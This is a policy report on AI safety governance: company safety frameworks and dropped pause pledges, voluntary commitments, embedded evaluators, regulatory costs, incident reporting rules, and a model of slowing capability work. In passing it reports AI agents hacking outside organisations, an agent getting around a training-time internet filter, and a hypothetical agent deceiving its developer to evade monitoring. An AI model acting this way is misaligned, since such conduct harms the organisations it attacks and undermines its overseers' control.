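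Even on the slower estimate, automated researchers would help most with failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. They propose training AI to predict new failures from a model's history, and turning a few examples of a failure into a realistic test. In METR's November results, models that were already good at coding could not yet design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use, which is a reason to doubt that this will work soon.

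## Whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments

Good safety methods protect people only if companies use them. President Trump has described the American approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Since 2023, AI companies have promised to test their models and to hold back any they can't make safe enough. If they keep these promises even when it costs them money, laws that require the same things are less necessary. But a company can rewrite a promise before keeping it becomes expensive, and this is harder to measure than a broken promise.

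### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling dangerous abilities in its AI models. It usually defines a threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the tests for whether a model has reached it. It also describes the safeguards the company must then have in place and who decides whether they are good enough.

Anthropic followed these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. After testing the model, the company could not rule out that it would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make such weapons. It therefore released the model with filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Days earlier, however, it had narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

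Other frameworks are vague about how release decisions are made. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

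Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The October 2024 version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without similar protection and created a serious risk.

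Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses access to the newest models, which it needs for safety research.

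Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, because a company is then most tempted to continue. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the significant lead that its policy now requires for a pause. Anthropic also said the old policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. If the threat of a pause contributed to that, removing the threat may weaken the company's incentive to develop them.

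The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost". According to the institute, one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems even when that is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, but its policy no longer rules out such a release when a competitor is close.

The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every company will pause only once the others do, none of them has to pause first. The companies' more recent calls for a joint slowdown have the same weakness, and the institute notes that they don't define what would start a pause or who would decide when it ends.

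One defence of the change is that an honest conditional policy is better than a promise the company would abandon under pressure. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but anyone who makes it concedes that competition limits what a company will promise on its own, as advocates of binding duties argue.

### Scores for earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protection of model weights. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the companies' public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

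These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret could still get a zero. Keeping security details secret is sometimes sensible, but it prevents the public from telling whether the company has kept its promise.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. They also committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. But each company sets its own risk thresholds, so it could avoid breaking the promise by raising them.

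Some signatories published no framework. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, still had none when the Future of Life Institute assessed it two years later. The institute also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can be deadly. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. These results suggest that a company can keep its Seoul promise without managing risk very well. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke the promise, because the promise was much less specific than the criteria.

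For the institute's broader index, published in July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. They reviewed public documents and answers to a survey, which five of the companies completed. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

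Every company did badly on "existential safety", which covers plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI. According to the summary, no company exceeded a C-, but the highest grade in the results table is a D+.

The institute campaigns for regulation and against superintelligence, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Two of the index's 37 indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Mistral complained that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

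The overall grades also depend on how seriously a reader takes existential risk. Anthropic's grades in the five areas other than existential risk average 2.8 on the American scale, slightly above a B- (2.7). But the finding that companies weakened their pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

### Costly restraint in 2026

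The index's evidence ends before most of the year's pauses. Companies held back some models because of test results. Anthropic gave Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, only to a small group of trusted partners such as technology companies and banks. In June it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stronger controls. When the company began releasing Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

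The Astra case is good evidence that a framework can work. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before it built the model, and its framework called for safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. Anthropic's earlier promises did not cover Mythos as clearly. In its previous policies, the company set formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but promised only to study hacking. It seems to have done more than it promised by limiting the model's release, although a limited release also saves computing power.

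Most of the pauses in training came after incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside hacking tests.

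In September, an OpenAI agent got around a filter that should have kept it off the internet during training. The company then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that OpenAI had not anticipated the problem when it wrote the old ones. Restraint after an incident is still valuable, but it comes too late for anyone already harmed. Learning mainly from accidents may be safe enough if the accidents stay small. Anthropic's training delay in November is an exception, since Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it.

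The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. Outsiders had little basis for judging whether the new safeguards justified either decision.

The companies were also under government pressure. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry by early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Companies might show less restraint if governments stopped threatening to act.

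### The White House Accord and voluntary testing

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of it. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems
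- give an internal team the power to check these controls and get problems fixed
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing this work

The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor has to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control can pass if it works the way the company meant it to. The yearly audits in Illinois have the same weakness.

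It is too early to judge whether the companies have kept to the accord. They and officials agreed on dates for its steps only on 3 December. Each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of that month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

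In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary government review of frontier models before their release. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Officials finished the rules by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish them. Semafor reported that leading companies had not seen the details before a government briefing, and that the review would probably resemble tests already under way. A developer that wasn't invited to the briefing would have had trouble deciding whether to take part in the review.

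Even a voluntary review can come with pressure. After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, a company may cooperate with government testers to avoid a worse alternative. This pressure makes cooperation more likely, but it weakens the claim that companies regulate themselves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in internal use. Embedded evaluators work inside the company so they can examine both these procedures and models still in development.

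Amodei promised on 12 September to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic opened its systems to a team from METR in October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
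|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; no internal Slack messages |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
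| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic may remove only narrow kinds of information | Two reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe METR's terms. Apollo's terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

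Anthropic has nearly kept its pledge, at least with METR, and had begun to accept outside criticism before making it. METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and published an original and an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the report. METR's later report on the pace of development at Anthropic, despite its redactions, gave the public information it would not otherwise have had.

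Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have this freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News. Accenture, another evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluations. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company.

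OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it does not provide employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the weaker White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

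OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The projects also have different purposes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, and Transluce will publish its conclusions. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems during training, which is useful but closer to consulting than to an independent audit.

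Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

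Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not learn what an employee had said.

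## What regulation costs, and what differing rules add

If governments replace voluntary promises with legal duties, companies will have to spend money on compliance, and customers may get some products later or not at all. Published estimates of the cost range from a few hundred million euros a year to hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they measure different things. Compliance costs are what a company spends on tests, documents and audits. Innovation forgone is the value of products that companies delay or never build. Fragmentation costs are the added expense of rules that differ from place to place, such as having to file three reports where one would do. A single national law would remove only the fragmentation costs, and it could raise the other two if it were stricter than the laws it replaced.

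### CCIA's $600 billion

The largest figure in the American debate is CCIA's claim that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to the news site CFO Dive. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, made the estimate in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) by adding two amounts.

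The smaller figure is $39 billion in savings on federal contracts. Wagener assumes that the government will spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, that AI makes the people who use it 15 per cent more productive, and that preemption would raise adoption by 20 per cent. Multiplying these numbers gives $39 billion, but the calculation is valid only if preemption leads an additional 20 per cent of all contractors' staff to use AI. If 40 per cent of staff would have used AI anyway, and preemption raised that share by a fifth to 48 per cent, the saving would be about $16 billion.

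The other $561 billion is assumed tax revenue. Wagener takes a forecast that AI will make American GDP 1.5 per cent larger by 2035. He adds up the extra GDP over the ten years, about $3.2 trillion, and assumes the government collects 17.3 per cent of it.

Arnon (2025) made that forecast in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* by comparing an economy that adopts AI with one that has none. CCIA credits the whole difference to preemption, which would be right only if state laws would otherwise cancel every gain from AI until 2035. It argues that conflicting laws would push most of the benefits beyond the ten years, but it does not estimate how much any law delays adoption. Its own 15 per cent figure describes workers who already use AI while state laws are in force.

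| Assumption | Contracts | Tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's estimate | $39 billion | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| Half the increase in adoption | $19.5 billion | $561 billion | About $580 billion |
| Half the increase in adoption and half the effect on GDP | $19.5 billion | $280.5 billion | $300 billion |
| Preemption accounts for a tenth of AI's effect on GDP | $39 billion | $56 billion | $95 billion |

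Halving the adoption assumption barely changes the total because the tax estimate does not use it. The total depends almost entirely on the share of AI's effect on GDP that state laws would prevent, and CCIA offers no evidence on that.

Some estimates of the federal budget savings from AI as a whole are lower than CCIA's figure for preemption alone. Arnon's "very preliminary" estimate is that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, combined his productivity forecast with rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office and got about $435 billion. They explain that a fixed tax share may be wrong because companies can deduct the cost of their AI investments, and because AI may shift income from wages to profits, which the government taxes differently. They also report a more optimistic estimate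 from the Budget Lab at Yale, which finds that under favourable assumptions about productivity, AI could reduce the deficit by about 1.6 per cent of GDP by 2035, or roughly $700 billion in that year alone. The reduction is about half as large once the model includes workers who lose their jobs. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that Yale researchers also found little change in federal revenue in 2030 if AI raises growth only slowly. All these estimates cover AI as a whole, so none of them shows what preemption would save.

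Six months before the $600 billion estimate, Wagener put the saving at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The earlier estimate was lower because he used a different growth forecast and counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year, without letting the growth accumulate.

### What the EU's AI Act costs companies

Estimates for the EU's AI Act are much smaller and mostly cover compliance. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission, divided the planned duties into tasks and priced the hours each would take. It estimated that a high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would need €29,277 of compliance work, or 17 per cent of the development cost. The largest items were accuracy and robustness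 (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). The study projected that the compliance cost would be about 36 per cent lower by 2025, at roughly €18,700, because companies would do some of this work without a law and would get better at it.

A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, for €193,000 to €330,000, and maintain it for €71,400 a year, a total of €550,000 to €687,000 over five years. A start-up with one product would bear the whole cost on that product, while a company with ten could spread most of it across them and pay perhaps €60,000 for each. This supports the argument that regulation favours large companies, at least for high-risk systems, though the Act already allows the smallest companies a simpler system.

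The study estimated the cost of a draft law before any company had complied with it, and left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, used the study to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected that the think tank had probably applied the 17 per cent to all investment in AI, although the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. Correcting for this and for work that companies would do anyway would reduce the estimate to about €2 billion.

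The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the cost to providers of high-risk systems at no more than €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It estimates that costs would be 34 per cent higher if companies had to comply before technical standards were ready, which was one of the reasons for delaying the duties. The 34 per cent comes from a survey in which 40 per cent of respondents gave no figure. The published answers produce that result only if those respondents are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives about 57 per cent.

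American business groups also cite compliance costs. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce writes that new Californian rules will cost small businesses in the state nearly $16,000 a year, and that a coffee shop owner might hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. But AI regulation accounts for only part of that figure, which combines privacy and cybersecurity rules with those on automated decisions. California's privacy law also covers few coffee shops, because it exempts most businesses with less than about $26 million in revenue unless they handle a great deal of personal data or make most of their money selling it.

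### What happened after the GDPR

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on innovation. The most similar law whose effects have been measured is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how companies use personal data in the EU since May 2018.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in EU and American technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect. EU companies got fewer deals and less money relative to American ones, and the effect was strongest for young companies and those that rely on data. An early version estimated the relative fall in the number of deals at about 18 per cent. Other changes in the two markets could explain some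 of the difference, although the timing suggests that the law contributed.

Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver studied 1,084 online firms in *Regulating Privacy Online* (2024) and found that recorded page views and online sales from EU users both fell by about 12 per cent. Part of the drop came from people who refused tracking and so disappeared from the data, though they kept browsing and buying.

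The same three researchers examined more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google, and concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent. Both effects had faded overall by the end of 2018, but not among advertising suppliers.

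*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a working paper by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR. The number of new apps fell by half. Other causes are hard to rule out because the law affected the whole store at once.

The GDPR studies are good evidence that a broad law can reduce investment and the number of new products. They are a better guide to the AI Act's high-risk duties than to laws on frontier developers, because the GDPR applies to almost every business that holds personal data, while SB 53 places most of its duties on a few large companies. The studies also mostly leave out what people gained in privacy, so an app that closed because it could no longer sell its users' locations counts as a loss.

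The GDPR studies provide even less evidence about fragmentation, because the GDPR replaced differing national laws with a single text. If anything, they show that uniform rules can be expensive.

### One incident in California, New York and the EU

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a large frontier developer discovers that it has lost control of one of its agents. The agent has broken into a hospital's computers, and a patient has died because treatment was delayed. The company sells the agent on both sides of the Atlantic, used more than 10^26 operations to train its model, and has signed the EU's code of practice.

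| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company must report | Loss of control that caused a death | Loss of control that caused a death | An incident that led to a death, directly or indirectly |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
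| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach; ten days for a death |
| Report due | 16 March | 4 March | 6 March |

The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the voluntary code sets the number of days. A company that has not signed the code must still report, but has no fixed deadline. California's separate 24-hour warning requirement would also apply if the agent still put lives in imminent danger.

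Most of the work is duplication, because all three authorities need to know what happened and when. The company could write one account by Thursday morning and adapt it for each. The EU's code also requires the chain of events, the company's response and an analysis of the cause, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

If the main report takes 100 hours of work at $300 an hour and two extra versions take 20 hours each, the total rises from $30,000 to $42,000. The extra $12,000 is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The short deadline may cost more, because after three days engineers may not know whether the agent acted by itself or a criminal was directing it. They would have to investigate and write at the same time, and someone suing the company might later quote mistakes in what it first wrote.

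These duties do not conflict, because the company can meet the shortest deadline and include everything that any authority requires. They come closest to conflicting if the hospital is in Europe, because the GDPR restricts sending its patients' data to the United States. But California requires only a short, plain statement of the incident, which need not identify anyone. There would be a real conflict if a state demanded the agent's complete logs.

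Small changes to the facts make the definitions matter more:

| What happens instead | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deceives its developer to evade monitoring and shows a much greater catastrophic risk, but does no harm | Report | Probably no report |
| Spies steal the model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days under the code |
| The agent unlawfully discriminates between patients, without physical injury | No report | Report within 15 days under the code |

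A company therefore needs people who can classify every serious event under both definitions, even in months when it reports nothing. In return, the EU learns of the theft and the American states learn of the deception. A single rule that used either definition would be cheaper but would leave either the theft or the deception unreported.

Governments could reduce duplicate reporting without adopting a single law. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept reports made under a federal rule at least as strict as its own, but not reports made under the laws of other states or the EU. In a 2025 working document, the European Commission describes a plan for companies to report cybersecurity incidents under several EU laws through one mechanism.

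Conflicts may be more common outside incident reporting. Keith reports that at the December panel, Matt Schruers of CCIA gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. A company might comply by checking a document and deleting it immediately, but it would then have trouble proving that it had checked.

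### Whether companies leave or withhold products

A frontier developer cannot avoid these laws by moving its headquarters. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever their provider is based, and SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention location. But a company can keep a product out of the EU.

Large companies have delayed or withheld products in the EU. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but waited until December to offer it in the EU. Apple brought its main AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after iPhones in the United States. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, does not let companies based in the EU use the models' ability to process images. Customers went without a product or feature in all three cases, though only for some months in the first two.

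These examples are weak evidence about AI laws in particular. Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's complaints were mainly about competition and data protection. Withholding a product also puts pressure on regulators, so a company's stated reason may be partly a negotiating position.

Companies sometimes withhold products from individual American states too. In 2018 Google did not offer users in Illinois or Texas a feature that matched selfies with paintings. Both states restrict the use of biometric data. Schruers warned that inconsistent rules could lead smaller services to leave some states altogether. That is plausible for a small company with few customers in a state, but a frontier developer is much less likely to leave California or New York, because leaving would cost far more than writing a report.

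### What differing rules are good for

Fiefia, the Utah legislator, defended state laws at the same panel by calling the states "laboratories of democracy". Data breach laws show how such experiments can work. American states began at different times to require companies to tell people when their data had been stolen, which let researchers compare states in a way that a single national law would not have allowed. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, used the different dates to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent.

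State experiments can also reveal the burdens of regulation. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2009), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that state medical privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by about a quarter. Similar comparisons between states could help legislators judge whether Colorado's notices or California's human reviews are worth the burden.

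Comparing outcomes between states works badly for rules on frontier developers. The same few companies operate in every state, so if audits in Illinois make a model safer, Californians benefit too, which leaves no unprotected group for comparison. Catastrophes are also too rare for a count of them to show whether a rule works. The Illinois audits could still show what an audit costs and what faults it finds, which Congress would need to know before requiring audits nationally.

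Having separate regulators also guards against regulatory capture, because a company that gains influence over one still has to deal with the others. It can protect against political pressure in the same way. After the White House opposed Utah's bill in February 2026 and the bill died, Illinois passed a stronger law within five months. But large companies can afford to lobby in many capitals at once, and a small state may have few experts to question their claims.

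Large markets can also set standards elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It happens when a company finds it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make different versions of a product, or when other governments copy EU law. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018, but Facebook changed its terms that year so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe would no longer come under its Irish subsidiary and the GDPR. The effect is therefore strongest when a company cannot easily separate its customers. If a developer trains one model for the whole world, testing it for biological risks covers users everywhere, but the developer can easily send incident reports only to the EU.

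So far, the rules on frontier developers have spread mostly within the United States. Three states now use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Colorado, which had moved closest to the EU's approach, replaced its act before it took effect.

When states copy one another, companies face fewer differences, but the states test fewer ideas. If all states use California's definition of a critical incident, none will find out what that definition misses. Butler, the head of EPIC, suggested at the panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. States would then experiment first, and companies would get a common standard later. Companies would still face some differences, because Butler would let stricter state laws stand unless they directly conflict with the federal one.

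## Whether slowing capability work would reduce the risk

Slowing capability work would delay useful products, so it makes sense only if it also makes a catastrophe less likely. A slower pace gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer, so it may not reduce the risk. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published three papers that weigh these effects in one mathematical model.

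### How the model works

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures danger by a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard *H* gives

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. A total hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 per cent.

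Some of the hazard builds up every month that a model is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developer's intentions. The rest comes from each increase in capability, since nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. Slowing capability work adds months of use but does not change how far capability has to rise. It also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, which reduces both kinds of hazard. If a slower pace doubles the time a dangerous model is in use, safety knowledge must at least halve that model's monthly hazard to make up for the extra exposure.

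Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a company's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The speed of capability research is

pace = φ × (*x* × *K*)^ε

Here *K* is the company's total compute and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. φ measures how much the company's best model speeds up research, and ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets ε at 1/2, so halving *x* reduces the pace to the square root of a half, or about 71 per cent, of its previous level.

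At 71 per cent of the pace, 18 months of work would normally take about 25.5 months. In the model it takes only 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months, because compute doubles every six months and the slower company reaches the later stages with more of it. Compute quadruples in a year, which doubles the pace of research when ε is 1/2. The research a full-speed company has accumulated by month *t* is therefore proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. The slower company finishes when

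0.71 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) = 1.83,

and this gives *t* ≈ 22.1.

### What the model predicts

The 18 months begin when AI can fully automate software engineering and end when it outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, half of compute goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Gan starts from a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe and compares several policies:

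| Policy | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 75 per cent |
| Safety gets 14.8 per cent of compute throughout, with the increase taken from customers | 18 | 58 per cent |
| Safety gets extra compute from customers, mostly early | 18 | 51 per cent |
| Capability research gets half its usual share, and safety still gets 5 per cent | 22 | 66 per cent |
| Best common rule for three companies, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47 per cent |
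| Best common rule for three companies, with no limit on delay | 69 | 6 per cent |

In the allocation paper's main result, the risk falls from 75 per cent at full speed to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the same approach reduces it to 14 per cent. Under this approach, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability, because early work reduces the hazard of every later model. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their services over the 18 months.

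This policy does almost as well as the common rule with a 12-month delay, and it doesn't delay any capability, so its success supports doing more safety research rather than slowing down. Letting the company also cut capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point at the same cost to customers.

The best source of extra compute for safety depends on how a company uses its compute now. Gan finds that taking it from capability research becomes the cheaper way to reduce risk if that research gets more than about 64 per cent of the company's compute. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. That points towards slowing capability research, although the 73 per cent also includes free users and other internal work.

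Much longer delays reduce the modelled risk far more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three competing companies with the same companies under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The rule would cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, which is close to a pause, and progress that takes 18 months under competition would take 69 months.

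A company that slows down alone achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the common rule does. If it adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its rivals cut their own research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57 per cent.

The three companies acting together would accept another month of delay if it reduced total hazard by 0.0025. A company racing the others would require a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds and each month of delay lowers its chance of winning the market.

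### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumed these inputs or took them from other people's judgements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40 per cent. The group gave the 40 per cent figure for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, and Gan chose to apply it to a pause. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that a year's delay would help a great deal, and calculates what follows.

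Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Researchers can count papers or measure how often a model deceives its users, but they can't convert either number into a change in the probability of catastrophe.

Cutting capability research without adding safety research can make a catastrophe more likely if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes. Below about 16 per cent of the assumed productivity, the extra months of exposure outweigh the knowledge gained, though adding safety research would still reduce the risk.

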